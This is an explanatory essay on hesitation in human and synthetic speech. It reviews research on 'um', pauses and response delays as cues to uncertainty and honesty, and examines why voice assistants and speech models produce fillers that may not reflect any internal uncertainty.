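# Synthetic hesitation as a misleading signal of uncertainty or deliberation

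## What counts as hesitation, and why might it carry information?

Synthetic hesitation is the use of the pauses, "ums" and slow starts of human speech in machine-generated speech. When a person hesitates, listeners take it as evidence of how sure, honest and thoughtful that person is. Speech systems now produce hesitations for other reasons. Some designers add them to make a voice sound more natural or to cover processing time, and some systems learn them from recordings of conversation.

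Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk which platform the York train leaves from, and she says, "Um, platform four." He hears some doubt and checks the board. The clerk said "um" while she searched her memory, and she searches longer when she knows less. The next day he asks the voice assistant on his phone, hears the same words in the same tone, and checks the board again. The assistant's "um" may not come from any such search. The software might have been just as likely to produce it before an answer that was certain to be right, and the traveller cannot hear the difference.

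### The sounds themselves

A hesitation cue is any audible sign of delay or difficulty in speaking. In *Disfluency in dialogue*, Finlayson and Corley (2012) asked students to name pictures in a numbered grid, and one sentence from their transcripts contains three kinds of cue: "In the fifth box there is a: [pause] um [pause] tape recording device." The colon marks a drawn-out "a." The gaps on either side of "um" are silent pauses, and the "um" itself is a filled pause, which many researchers call a filler.

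A repetition is a word or phrase that the speaker immediately says again. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, give the example of a British academic who said it would be a good thing "if, uh, if Oscar went". A response delay is the time between the end of a question and the start of the answer. In an experiment they describe, an experimenter asked a student in which sport the Stanley Cup is awarded. The student stayed silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". The delay was measured up to "hockey", so it included the "um".

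All of these are types of disfluency, a wider class that covers any break in the flow of speech. It also includes self-corrections, as when a radio announcer gives the temperature as seventy-two degrees Celsius, apologizes and says seventeen. Finlayson and Corley put the overall rate at about six disfluencies per hundred spoken words. Pronunciation can also show trouble. Fox Tree and Clark (1997), in *Pronouncing "the" as "thee" to signal problems in speaking*, found that English speakers say "thee" for "the" when they are about to break off and deal with a problem. Prosody (the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech) affects how a listener hears all these cues.

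The boundaries of hesitation are unclear. Verdonik, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2025), in *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech*, note that researchers often exclude silent pauses and drawn-out words from their counts because people annotating recordings disagree about which ones qualify. Much of what researchers know about hesitation is therefore about "um" and "uh".

### A word or a symptom?

Psychologists disagree about what an "um" is. Clark and Fox Tree argue that it is an English word, an interjection like "oh" or "well", which speakers choose in order to announce a delay. In their account, speakers say "uh" when they expect a minor delay and "um" when they expect a major one. Their main evidence comes from the London–Lund corpus, 170,000 words of conversation among British adults, most of whom did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh"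 29% of the time. Within clauses, where silences are most disruptive, speakers said "um" before 4% of short silences and 21% of long ones, compared with 4% and 10% for "uh". In the quiz that included the Stanley Cup question, students who said "um" took an average of 8.83 seconds to answer, compared with 2.65 seconds for those who said "uh" and 2.23 for those who said neither. The students seem to have predicted how long they would need to find an answer.

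Clark and Fox Tree also present evidence that speakers control their use of fillers. Lecturers at Columbia University produced 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more when lecturing. If pauses automatically produced fillers, the lectures should have contained more of them. In another experiment, people who talked in time to a metronome used 2.06 fillers a minute, and people who talked freely used 8.98, at the same overall pace. The choice to use a filler need not be conscious. Clark and Fox Tree compare it to choosing between "the" and "a", which speakers do constantly without noticing, and Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley (2023), in *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic Realisation*, likewise describe filled pauses as rarely conscious or deliberate.

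The rival account treats "um" as a by-product of speech stalling when planning stalls. Listeners learn to associate the sound with the delay and use that association. Martin Corley and Oliver Stewart took this position in a 2008 review, concluding that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitation but that there is little evidence that speakers produce it intentionally. Finlayson and Corley compare hesitation to smoke, which is evidence of fire to anyone who sees it, even though it isn't an intentional signal.

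In *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, a later reply on the linguistics blog Language Log, Clark and Fox Tree objected that Corley and Stewart had relied on studies of listeners, which cannot settle what speakers are doing. Their best argument is about pronunciation. People who hesitate after "the" often fuse it with "uh" to make "thee-yuh", a single unit stressed on the first syllable, but nobody fuses "the" with a cough this way. A speaker who ran into trouble after starting to say an ordinary "thuh" could not end up with "thee-yuh", so the speaker must have planned the "uh" before starting the word.

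Finlayson and Corley reasoned that if "um" is a message to a listener, people should say it more often when a listener is present. To test this, they had 20 students name pictures aloud, both alone, for what the students believed was a collection of speech sounds, and with a partner who had to arrange matching cards. The partner, who was working for the experimenters, used unusual names for some of the objects. The students adapted their vocabulary to the partner, choosing the unusual name 47% of the time after hearing it and 11% when alone. Their fluency barely changed. On pictures that were hard to name, they stumbled in 18% of descriptions alone and 23% with the partner, a difference easily explained by chance. A repeat with 24 students and blurred pictures gave 31% and 35%.

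The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the signal account, and Finlayson and Corley claim only that. It is a weak test of "um" in particular, because only 82 of the 690 disfluencies they counted across both experiments were "uh" or "um". Most were silences and drawn-out words. Clark and Fox Tree had also reported "um" in recorded monologues and answering-machine messages, so they would not expect speakers to stop saying it when the partner leaves the room.

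Newer evidence on formality is also less consistent. Verdonik and colleagues compared public and private speech in Slovenian and found fewer disfluencies overall in public but more filled pauses, the reverse of the pattern among the Columbia lecturers. They suggest longer turns, time pressure and stress as explanations, but caution that the two samples came from different speakers. If stress does increase filled pauses where speakers most want to sound polished, at least some of those pauses are outside their control. Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2023), in *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, reviewed research on both sides, called the results mixed and allowed that speakers may do both, depending on the context. *The Use of Filled Pauses Across Multiple Discourse Contexts* describes another compromise from recent work, in which "uh" reflects the speaker's own search for a word and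 "um" is for the listener's benefit.

The two accounts imply different risks for listeners. If hesitation is a chosen signal, it is only as reliable as the speaker's judgement and good faith. An interviewee with a ready answer can say "um" to seem reflective, and a nervous one can train herself to leave it out; the recorded inaugural speeches of US presidents from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um". If hesitation is a by-product of difficulty, it doesn't depend on good faith, but it is informative only as long as difficulty causes it. A synthetic voice can mislead listeners on either account, because it can say "um" when no delay is expected or when there is no difficulty behind it.

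### "Um" never meant only "I am unsure"

Clark and Fox Tree collected sixteen interpretations of "uh" and "um" from earlier research and their own recordings. Besides doubt, the most familiar is that the speaker wants to keep the turn, the right to go on talking, since silence would invite interruption. But the same sound can also give the turn away. In one of their recordings, a job applicant says, "and now I have to see the, uh", and the interviewer supplies the name of the next person on her list. Since one sound serves both purposes, Clark and Fox Tree argue that neither can be its basic meaning. Each is an implicature, which the listener infers by asking why the speaker would announce a delay at that moment.

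Jiang, Ekstedt and Skantze (2023), in *What Makes a Good Pause?*, measured the turn-keeping effect with a computer model trained on telephone conversations to predict which of two people will speak next. They took 5,316 filled pauses from real calls, deleted each one, added ten seconds of silence and recorded when the model began to predict that the other person would speak. This prediction came later when the filler was left in, but the effect was smaller than they expected, probably because intonation and unfinished grammar already indicated that more was coming. The effect was stronger when they inserted fillers after yes-or-no questions, where a reply is plainly due. The filler's pitch, loudness and length all mattered, but the choice between "uh" and "um" made no significant difference of its own. Jiang and colleagues treat that as evidence against Clark and Fox Tree, but the test is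 indirect because it measured a model's predictions of who would speak next, not people's expectations of how long the speaker would delay.

A filled pause can also signal that something unfamiliar is coming. Barr and Seyfeddinipur's *The Role of Fillers* (2010) reports that listeners who hear one may expect a change of topic or an object that is hard to describe. Dinkar and colleagues report from the same work that a cough or sniffle of equal length does not raise the expectation of something new in the same way. Eye-tracking research in *Learning the meaning of "um"* (2011) suggests that by the age of two and a half, children use disfluencies to work out what a speaker is about to refer to.

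Hesitation can also signal reluctance. Dinkar and colleagues repeat an example in which one person asks to borrow a book and the other replies, "um... all right." The "um" suggests that the owner would rather keep the book, not that she is unsure of a fact. Fillers also have social associations. In the two experiments reported in *Listener and reader perceptions of um and uh*, people associated "um" with hesitancy, femininity, politeness and thoughtfulness, but "uh" mainly with hesitancy.

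So the listener has to infer the reason for the delay, usually from the situation. After a request, the obvious reason is unwillingness. After a factual question, it is that the speaker is searching for the answer, which is why the traveller heard doubt about the platform. The inference weakens when another explanation is available. Langlois (2019), in *Does experience change the informativity of disfluency*, notes that listeners infer less from a disfluency once they attribute it to a characteristic of the speaker, such as a stutter or a foreign first language.

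### Informative and decorative hesitation

Cue validity is how well a cue predicts what people take it to indicate. Suppose a quiz contestant answers 100 questions. She says "um" before 20 of her answers and gets 10 of those right, and she gets 72 of the other 80 right. She is right 50% of the time after an "um" and 90% of the time otherwise, so "um" helps a listener judge whether she is right. If the 20 "ums" were instead scattered at random over the same answers, she would on average be right 82% of the time with or without an "um", and hearing one would no longer help the listener.

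How reliable a hesitation is as a cue depends on the speaker and the kind of question. Among the 65 people who spoke most in the London–Lund recordings, Clark and Fox Tree found rates from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per thousand words. An "um" is unusual from someone near the bottom of that range but close to habitual from someone near the top, and a stranger who hears only one answer cannot tell which sort of speaker gave it.

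A listener is well calibrated if his confidence in answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the answers he gives an 80% chance should turn out correct. In the scattered version of the quiz, a listener who ignores the "ums" and gives every answer an 82% chance is well calibrated. One who drops to 50% at each "um" is too doubtful of 20 answers that are just as likely to be right as the others.

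A machine's hesitation can be informative only if it reflects something in the machine. Internal uncertainty is a property of a system that can be measured and that predicts how likely the system's answer is to be wrong. It does not require a feeling of doubt. An engineer might put the platform question to the assistant twenty times and count the replies. Disagreement is low if nineteen of them give platform four, and high if they are spread over four, seven and nine. If answers with high disagreement are wrong more often, disagreement is a measure of internal uncertainty.

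A hesitation is decorative when its occurrence does not depend on that uncertainty. Put as a probability, the system is as likely to say "um" when its internal uncertainty is low as when it is high:

P("um" | low uncertainty) = P("um" | high uncertainty)

Hesitation is "decorative" if it has no statistical link to error, whatever the designer intended. Random "ums" are decorative whether the designer adds them to make a voice seem friendly or humble. An "um" meant to warn of shaky answers is also decorative if it is tied to a measurement that turns out to have no relation to error. Hesitation can also carry some information by accident. For example, a system that learned from recorded conversation might say "um" more often before rare names and might also get those names wrong more often.

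A decorative "um" can still be accurate in some respects. Suppose the assistant says "um" whenever the railway's timetable server is slow to respond, and the server is slow at busy hours regardless of the question. The "um" accurately signals a delay, which is what Clark and Fox Tree take the word to mean. But the traveller, who took it for doubt about the platform, has learned nothing about whether the train leaves from platform four.

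## What do human hesitations reveal about knowledge and honesty?

The traveller who checks the board after a clerk says "um" assumes that hesitant clerks are wrong more often than fluent ones. Human hesitation is a fairly good guide to how sure a speaker feels, a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right, and a very poor guide to whether the speaker is lying. Listeners readily use it to judge all three.

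### How sure the speaker feels

Psychologists have studied this mainly through the feeling of knowing, a person's estimate of whether they would recognize an answer, even if they cannot produce it now. Someone who cannot name the capital of Switzerland may be confident that they could pick it out of a list, or equally confident that a list would not help. In a typical experiment, using a method J. T. Hart introduced in 1965, people try to answer a set of questions, rate their feeling of knowing for each, and then take a multiple-choice test that shows whether their ratings were accurate.

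Smith and Clark used this procedure in *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993). They asked each student 40 factual questions, including the one about the Stanley Cup, in a conversational setting. The weaker a student's feeling of knowing, the longer the student took to answer and the more often they said "uh" or "um", added a hedge such as "I guess", or raised their pitch at the end.

When students could not answer, the relation between delay and knowledge reversed, and those with a stronger feeling of knowing took longer to say "I don't know." This makes sense if the delay reflects a search of memory. Someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup has nothing to search for, while someone with the name of the sport on the tip of their tongue keeps trying. A long pause therefore suggests doubt when it comes before "hockey," but some knowledge of the subject when it comes before "I don't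 know."

In *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003) repeated the quiz in Dutch and filmed it. An unseen experimenter asked 20 students and staff at Tilburg University 40 questions. The highest scorer won a small prize, so people had a reason to guess. One question was who illustrated a famous Dutch children's book. One person gave the correct answer, "Fiep Westendorp", at once. Another gave the same name but said "uh" first and paused briefly in the middle. A third paused and offered the wrong name as a question.

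Transcribers marked all 800 responses for delays, fillers, final pitch and facial expressions, independently of the speakers' ratings. The table shows the average feeling of knowing, on a scale from 1 to 7, for responses with and without each of the three vocal cues.

| Cue | Answers with the cue | Answers without it | "I don't know" with the cue | "I don't know" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
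| Filled pause | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Delay before speaking | 5.24 | 6.54 | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| High pitch at the end | 6.08 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 2.85 |

Each cue was associated with a weaker feeling of knowing when speakers gave an answer and a stronger one when they said "I don't know". Smith and Clark had found this reversal for delay, and it also held for fillers and pitch. The figures for "I don't know" are less reliable because they come from only 96 responses, compared with 704 answers.

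The cues were more informative in combination. Swerts and colleagues counted the vocal and facial cues in each response and compared the count with the speaker's rating. The correlation was −0.42 for answers and 0.46 for "I don't know" responses, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation for answers is much stronger than chance would produce, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how sure people felt about their answers.

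On average, an "um" reflected only slight doubt. People whose answers contained a filler still rated their feeling of knowing at 5.79 out of 7. This was partly because the quiz was easy, and speakers gave 61% of the questions the top rating. But a listener who takes "um" to mean that the speaker is guessing will usually overestimate the speaker's doubt. The clerk who said "Um, platform four" was probably a little less sure than usual but still fairly sure.

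Speakers also have reasons to show doubt, and Swerts and colleagues describe two that Smith and Clark proposed. Answering without any sign of doubt implies certainty, which an honest speaker will want to avoid when she is unsure. Showing doubt also protects her reputation, because a wrong answer looks less foolish if she gave it tentatively. Both reasons apply to a student taking a quiz, but they apply less to someone selling a used car, who gains by sounding sure. The link found in these experiments may therefore not be as strong for speakers who want to persuade.

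### What listeners make of it

Hesitation can be informative without listeners noticing it. To find out whether they use it, researchers measure the feeling of another's knowing, a listener's estimate of how likely a speaker is to know the answer. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The feeling of another's knowing*, repeated Smith and Clark's quiz and played the recorded responses to new listeners. Answers that came after a long delay or ended on a rising pitch received lower ratings. When the response was "I don't know", a longer delay led to higher ratings. Listeners evidently interpreted a pause before an answer differently from a pause before an admission of ignorance.

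In natural recordings, a speaker who pauses may also sound different in other ways, so Brennan and Williams edited some responses to make the delay either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after one second than after five, but rated "I don't know" higher after five. Compared with silent pauses, filled pauses lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of "I don't know". Because the experimenters had chosen the length of the delay, it no longer reflected the speaker's memory, but listeners could not know that and still treated it as evidence.

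Swerts and colleagues tested whether the face adds anything to the voice. They had 120 students rate 60 of the filmed responses from 1 to 7. One group had sound and picture, one had only sound, and one had only the picture. With only sound, responses from speakers with a strong feeling of knowing averaged 4.89 and the rest averaged 2.67, a gap of 2.2 points. The gap was 1.5 points with only the picture and 2.7 with both. Most of the information was therefore available from the voice, which is all a telephone caller has. The students also found answers easier to judge than "I don't know" responses, with gaps of 2.6 and 1.7 points.

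These gaps probably overstate how well people do in ordinary conversation. For each speaker, Swerts and colleagues used only responses from the two highest and two lowest rating levels that the speaker gave, so listeners never judged the middling cases. The comparison also doesn't fully separate voice from face, because a viewer of a silent film can see how long someone waits before opening their mouth. Swerts and colleagues point this out and planned to repeat the experiment with the opening pauses removed.

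How reliably hesitation signals doubt also depends on who is speaking. *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) compared the 20 adults with 21 children aged seven and eight. The children showed some of the same signs when they were unsure, but the differences were smaller and less often statistically significant. Adults and children who watched the recordings judged the adult speakers' uncertainty more accurately than the children's, and the child judges were less accurate overall. Children of that age seem to be still learning both to show doubt and to recognize it, so their pauses are weaker evidence of doubt than an adult's.

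Gestures do not seem to cancel the effect of stumbling on how knowledgeable a speaker seems. Avcı, Eskenazi and Göksun, in *Investigating the Influence of Disfluencies and Gestures in Assessing Others' Knowledge*, showed 42 people short videos of fluent and disfluent speakers, with and without hand gestures. Dolan (2025) reports in a news article, *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, that the speakers were giving directions and that viewers rated the fluent ones as more knowledgeable whether or not they gestured. The researchers then hired an actress to record the same kind of material for 43 new viewers, keeping the background, lighting and camera angle constant. She spoke fluently or with scripted stumbles while keeping her hands still, drawing shapes in the air or beating time to her words. The stumbles again lowered her ratings, and the gestures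 made no difference.

The second experiment matters more here because the actress was following a script and knew her lines equally well in both versions. Her stumbles didn't reflect what she knew, but viewers still rated her lower for them. The result does not isolate the effect of "um", however, because the stumbles in this research included self-corrections. A listener who has just heard a speaker give a wrong direction has better grounds for doubt than one who has heard a pause.

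### Feeling sure and being right

A traveller asks a clerk whether the train leaves from platform four. The clerk's hesitation helps the traveller judge the answer only if people hesitate more when they feel unsure and are wrong more often when they feel that way.

Swerts and colleagues found evidence for both links. Speakers who answered correctly had rated their feeling of knowing at 6.55 out of 7 on average, and those who answered incorrectly at 5.29. But 5.29 is still high, so many wrong answers came from people who felt fairly sure and had less reason to hesitate. The experiment did not directly test whether hesitant answers were wrong more often.

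Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, tested whether disfluencies reflect a speaker's confidence and knowledge. They asked 50 Turkish speakers 40 general-knowledge questions, such as how many eyes a bee has. Participants rated their feeling of knowing before seeing four possible answers. They then reasoned aloud, chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4. Yılmaz and colleagues counted the disfluencies per hundred words in each response. People were less confident after reasoning more disfluently, but disfluency predicted neither their earlier feeling of knowing nor whether their answer was right.

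Even the link with confidence was small. An increase in disfluency of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values are spread, was associated with a drop in confidence of only 0.08 points on the four-point scale. The finding about correctness also doesn't prove that there is no link. The estimate is uncertain enough that the odds of a right answer could fall by up to about 15% with each such increase in disfluency, or rise slightly.

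This experiment and the Dutch one may have produced different results for several reasons. The Turkish speakers faced much harder questions, because the researchers had removed the easiest ones, and they got 844 of 1,986 right. They also spoke about 37 words per question, whereas the Dutch speakers typically gave a name or a short phrase. Finally, Yılmaz and colleagues counted every silence longer than a fifth of a second, as well as fillers, repetitions and corrections. By that standard, 96% of the responses contained at least one disfluency. Silences that short are common in fluent speech, so counting them may have hidden a link between correctness and the longer pauses that a listener would notice.

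The timing of the ratings matters too. Smith and Clark's students, like the Dutch speakers, rated their feeling of knowing after they had tried to answer. By then they had heard themselves hesitate, and struggling over an answer may itself make someone feel less sure. Yılmaz and colleagues asked for the feeling of knowing before anyone spoke and found no link between it and disfluency, but they did find a link between disfluency and the confidence people reported afterwards. They think disfluency may act as a cue to the speaker as well as result from doubt. If so, some of the agreement between speakers and listeners in these experiments arises because both are responding to the same disfluencies.

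A clerk's short reply to a factual question is more like an answer in the Dutch quiz, so an "um" probably makes an error somewhat more likely. When someone thinks aloud in a long explanation, the Turkish results give a listener little reason to trust the fluent parts more than the halting ones.

### Why hesitant speakers sound dishonest

Listeners also judge honesty from hesitations. Barr and Seyfeddinipur cite work by Jean Fox Tree in which hesitations affected how honest people thought a speaker was, and how comfortable with the topic. Judging honesty is separate from judging knowledge, since a clerk can honestly admit to not knowing a train's platform, and a car dealer can lie about brakes he knows are faulty.

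Loy, Rohde and Corley, in *Effects of Disfluency in Online Interpretation of Deception* (2017), measured how quickly disfluency makes listeners suspect a lie. Participants played a game in which a recorded speaker named the location of a hidden prize and might be lying. As they listened, their eye and mouse movements tended towards the named location when the speaker was fluent and towards the other location when she was disfluent. The difference appeared soon after the start of the word that named the location, whether the disfluency came at the beginning of the sentence or in the middle. Participants knew that the speaker might deceive them, which made lying an obvious explanation for a pause. Listeners without that warning, such as a traveller at a ticket window, may never think of it.

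One reason for the suspicion may be that an uncertain voice and a dishonest voice sound alike. In *Listeners' Perceptions of the Certainty and Honesty of a Speaker* (2021), Goupil and colleagues randomly varied the pitch, loudness and speed of spoken words and asked listeners how certain or how honest the speaker sounded. Much the same pattern drove both judgements. Words sounded more certain and more honest when they were quicker and louder and fell in pitch at the end. The pattern did not depend on the listeners' native language. The experiments used only single words and did not directly test "um", but they suggest that a speaker who slows down and lets her pitch rise because she is unsure will also sound less honest, even if she has nothing to hide.

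Delay alone has a similar effect. In *Slow Lies* (2021), Ziano and Wang reported 14 experiments with 7,565 American, British and French participants, who consistently judged slow replies less sincere than fast ones in situations ranging from everyday conversation to police interrogation. Participants attributed the delay to the speaker suppressing the truth, which comes to mind automatically, and making something up. The effect shrank when the answer was socially undesirable, which fits this reasoning because people seldom invent an answer that makes them look bad.

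### Do liars hesitate more?

The theory behind that explanation is plausible. Inventing a story should be harder than remembering one, and people hesitate more when speaking is hard. But liars can also prepare, and they know what listeners expect of them.

The largest body of evidence gives little support to the theory that liars hesitate more than truth-tellers. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between lies and truthful statements. For filled pauses, silent pauses and response delay, the average difference was no more than 0.02 standard deviations. If response delays follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would take longer to respond than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

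In the same analysis, liars who had no chance to plan tended to respond more slowly than truth-tellers, while liars who had planned tended to respond more quickly. Sporer and Schwandt's *Paraverbal Indicators of Deception* (2006) found slightly longer delays before lies overall. But small effects are of little use to a listener who hears one reply. Even if the difference were 0.2 standard deviations, ten times what DePaulo and colleagues found, a liar would respond more slowly than a truth-teller only about 56% of the time. Listeners also seldom know whether a speaker has had time to prepare.

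Some experiments have even found the opposite of what listeners expect. In *Um, I Can Tell You're Lying* (2010), Arciuli, Mallard and Villar found that people said "um" less often when lying than when telling the truth, and that their "ums" were shorter. In *Cues to Lying May Be Deceptive* (2018), Loy, Rohde and Corley had pairs play a version of the treasure game in which the speaker could see where the treasure was and tried to mislead the listener. Listeners mainly suspected statements that showed signs of mental difficulty, but speakers were less likely to show those signs when they lied. Loy and colleagues suggest that liars anticipate what listeners will look for and suppress it.

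If liars do suppress their hesitations, this adds to the metronome experiment's evidence that speakers can partly control them. Truthful speakers have no reason to suppress theirs, so listeners who take hesitation as a sign of lying end up suspecting truthful speakers instead of liars.

Laboratory lies are limited evidence because many participants are students who lie on an experimenter's instructions and lose little if caught. A suspect in a murder inquiry is under more strain, whether guilty or innocent, and Ziano and Wang warn that an innocent suspect who answers slowly may look guilty. People are also poor at detecting lies in general. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

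Hesitation is therefore a partly valid cue to how much a speaker knows, but it is nearly useless as a cue to lying. A machine's "um" can mislead in two ways. If it makes the traveller doubt the platform, he is relying on an inference that often works with people but fails with the machine. If a customer-service voice says "um" before refusing him a refund and he concludes that the company is hiding something, he is making a mistake he would probably also have made with a human agent. Linking the machine's "um" to its internal uncertainty could make the first inference work again, but it would not make the second more reliable.

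### When listeners know another cause

A hesitation is less informative when the speaker has another known reason to hesitate. Suppose the clerk answers 100 questions and is unsure of 20 of them. She says "um" before 12 of the 20 and before 16 of the other 80. Of her 28 "ums", 12 come with doubt, so hearing one should raise the traveller's estimate that she is unsure from 20% to 43%. Now suppose she is working in a second language and says "um" before 60% of her answers, whether she is sure or not. Only 12 of those 60 "ums" come with doubt, so hearing one should leave his estimate at 20%.

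People do adjust this way, at least when someone tells them about the other cause. Arnold and colleagues (2007), whose work Barr and Seyfeddinipur summarize, had listeners follow instructions to click on pictures. When a speaker said "click on thee uh", listeners expected her to mean an unusual shape that was hard to describe rather than an everyday object such as an apple. The researchers told some listeners that the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes ordinary objects hard to recognize. Those listeners no longer expected the unusual shape, since a speaker with that condition could hesitate just as easily over an apple.

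Barr and Seyfeddinipur examined whether listeners also keep track of what each speaker has been talking about. In their experiment, 92 students heard recorded descriptions of abstract images and clicked on the image they thought the speaker meant. In each round, four descriptions made two images familiar. A woman's voice then described a third image for the first time, sometimes after an "um", while the screen showed it beside one of the familiar images. In half of the rounds, she had also given the earlier descriptions. In the other half, a man had given them, so both images were new to her although one was familiar to the listener.

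Listeners' expectations after an "um" depended on what was new for the current speaker. If they had merely learned that "um" tends to come before new things, they would have moved the mouse towards the image that was new to themselves, whoever was speaking. Barr and Seyfeddinipur conclude that listeners consider why this particular person would be having trouble at that moment.

This skill has limits. Arnold and colleagues found no evidence that listeners could revise their expectations from one instruction to the next. In a related eye-tracking experiment with invented names, listeners judged a name's difficulty by their own experience of it and did not adjust for what the speaker could be assumed to know. These studies also measured which object listeners expected to hear about, not how much they doubted an answer. Applying them to the clerk's "um" assumes that people reason about doubt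 the same way they reason about reference.

In Ziano and Wang's experiments, a slow reply harmed a speaker's apparent sincerity less when participants could attribute the delay to mental effort, as when a question plainly requires thought. People take the same kind of delay as evidence of effort when they judge the quality of a decision. Ziano and Wang also found that telling participants to ignore response speed reduced its effect on their judgements.

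In all of these cases, the listener either learned about the other cause from an experimenter or could work it out from the situation. The traveller can hear that a clerk is speaking a second language and see that she is reading a timetable while she talks. When the assistant on his phone says "um", he has no comparable evidence about what the software was doing, so he assumes the explanation that usually fits a person.

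## Why do talking machines hesitate?

A voice assistant may say "um" because someone wrote it into the text that the software reads aloud, because the software learned it from recordings of people talking, or because another program is still working on the answer. A silence before the answer may also be a real delay caused by computation or a slow connection. The cause determines what a listener can infer from the hesitation.

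### Hesitations that someone wrote

Text-to-speech software reads out the text it receives, so the simplest way to make it say "um" is to type "um". A designer can type it into a stock reply, or tell the language model that composes the replies to write the way people talk. Many systems also accept tags, which are short codes in the text that control the delivery, for example by adding a half-second pause. Google added "ums" to Duplex, the telephone-booking assistant it demonstrated in 2018.

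Designers can also script hesitation earlier, when they record the voice. IBM Research's *Training a customer service bot to sound more human* describes how researchers recorded an actor playing a service agent. They gave each line one of ten labels, such as "empathy" or "surprise", and scattered "um", "huh?" and "aha!" through the script. One of them called it "rehearsed spontaneity". The actor was reading scripted lines, not searching for words, so each "um" marks a place where a scriptwriter thought hesitation would sound natural.

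How informative a written "um" is depends on how its placement was decided. If a program adds one to every third reply, they have no connection with errors. A language model told to sound casual might put more of them before unfamiliar names, because people do so in the transcripts it learned from. A designer could also base their placement on a measurement of uncertainty, as a few research systems do.

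### Hesitations learned from recordings

Newer speech software can say an "um" that nobody typed. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (Wang and Székely, 2024) tests Bark, an open-source model that turns text into speech much as a language model continues a text. Bark represents speech as coded units. Its first two stages generate these units one at a time, choosing each from those likely to come next, and its third and last stage adds finer detail to the sound in parallel. A short sample of recorded speech sets the voice.

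The researchers had Bark read 2,400 lines of written everyday dialogue in ten voices and counted the fillers with speech-recognition software. One voice added an average of 0.55 fillers per line, while four voices added practically none. VITS, a conventional text-to-speech system, added almost none to the same lines in any voice. Bark also paused longer, averaging 0.27 to 0.65 seconds per line depending on the voice, compared with 0.18 to 0.22 for VITS. The software missed some fillers, so the true rates were probably higher.

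Every voice read the same lines, so the voice sample, rather than the difficulty of the text, explains why one voice averaged one filler every two lines and another added almost none. Bark also had the full text before it started to speak, so its fillers could not reflect indecision about what to answer. They might still fall before the kinds of words that made people in the recordings hesitate, but Wang and Székely did not test that.

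A speech-to-speech model has no fixed text to read, so it can learn when to hesitate along with what to say. *The Sound of Conversation* describes an early example, the Dialogue Transformer Language Model, which learned to reproduce pauses and interruptions from both sides of recorded telephone calls. NVIDIA says it had difficulty finding recordings that covered a broad range of topics and also contained pauses, interruptions and backchannels, the "mhm" sounds of a person listening. *PersonaPlex* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's own speech-to-speech model, reports a large training set of artificial conversations. Language models wrote these conversations and text-to-speech software voiced them, so any hesitation that a model learns from them is copied from another machine.

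### Silences that are real delays

A voice system may also be silent because it is still processing. Many assistants use a chain of programs in which one transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply and a third program speaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of this type that was slow, with long pauses. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) report an average delay of 1.47 seconds in a chain they built themselves. Systems that rely on remote servers must also wait for the network, and congestion or a weak connection can lengthen the silence unpredictably.

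Some of the delay can come from detecting whether the user has finished speaking. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which replaced the chain with a single audio model, used silence to detect this, so it had to wait briefly before every reply, however easy the question.

Other delays depend on the question. PolyAI's *Can AI really hear a call the way a person does?* says the company trained its telephone model to reason at length only when the extra time is worthwhile, which is on about 20% of requests. On the median request, reasoning adds no delay. If this is accurate, an unusually long silence may indicate a hard question. The answer is not necessarily more likely to be wrong, because the extra reasoning may have corrected a mistake that a quick reply would have contained.

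### Fillers that cover the wait

Designers fill these silences because people dislike them. In the experiment by Maslych and colleagues, 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked freely with nine computer-generated characters, including a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. The researchers timed the replies to begin about 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped talking. During the wait, some characters stood idle and others displayed a loading icon with a processing sound. The rest acted out thinking by touching their chin or the back of their head and saying something like "Hmm, let's see..." The software picked the gesture and the phrase at random.

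After each conversation, participants rated how quickly the character had started to respond meaningfully. Longer delays lowered these ratings. At 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, participants rated characters that acted out thinking as quicker than idle ones with the same delay. The loading icon made no reliable difference.

The fillers did less to make the characters seem competent. Participants rated whether each character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a delay of 6.5 seconds lowered this rating compared with 1.5 seconds. The type of filler had a small overall effect on competence, but no comparison between acted thinking and an idle wait was significant at any delay after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants chose acted thinking as their favourite for future applications.

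The experiment always paired the voice with the gestures, so it cannot show how much the "hmm" contributed. It does show that a filler can work well for a designer while carrying no information about the answer. The software needed only about 1.5 seconds to produce a reply, so at the longer delays the answer was usually ready while the character was still scratching its head.

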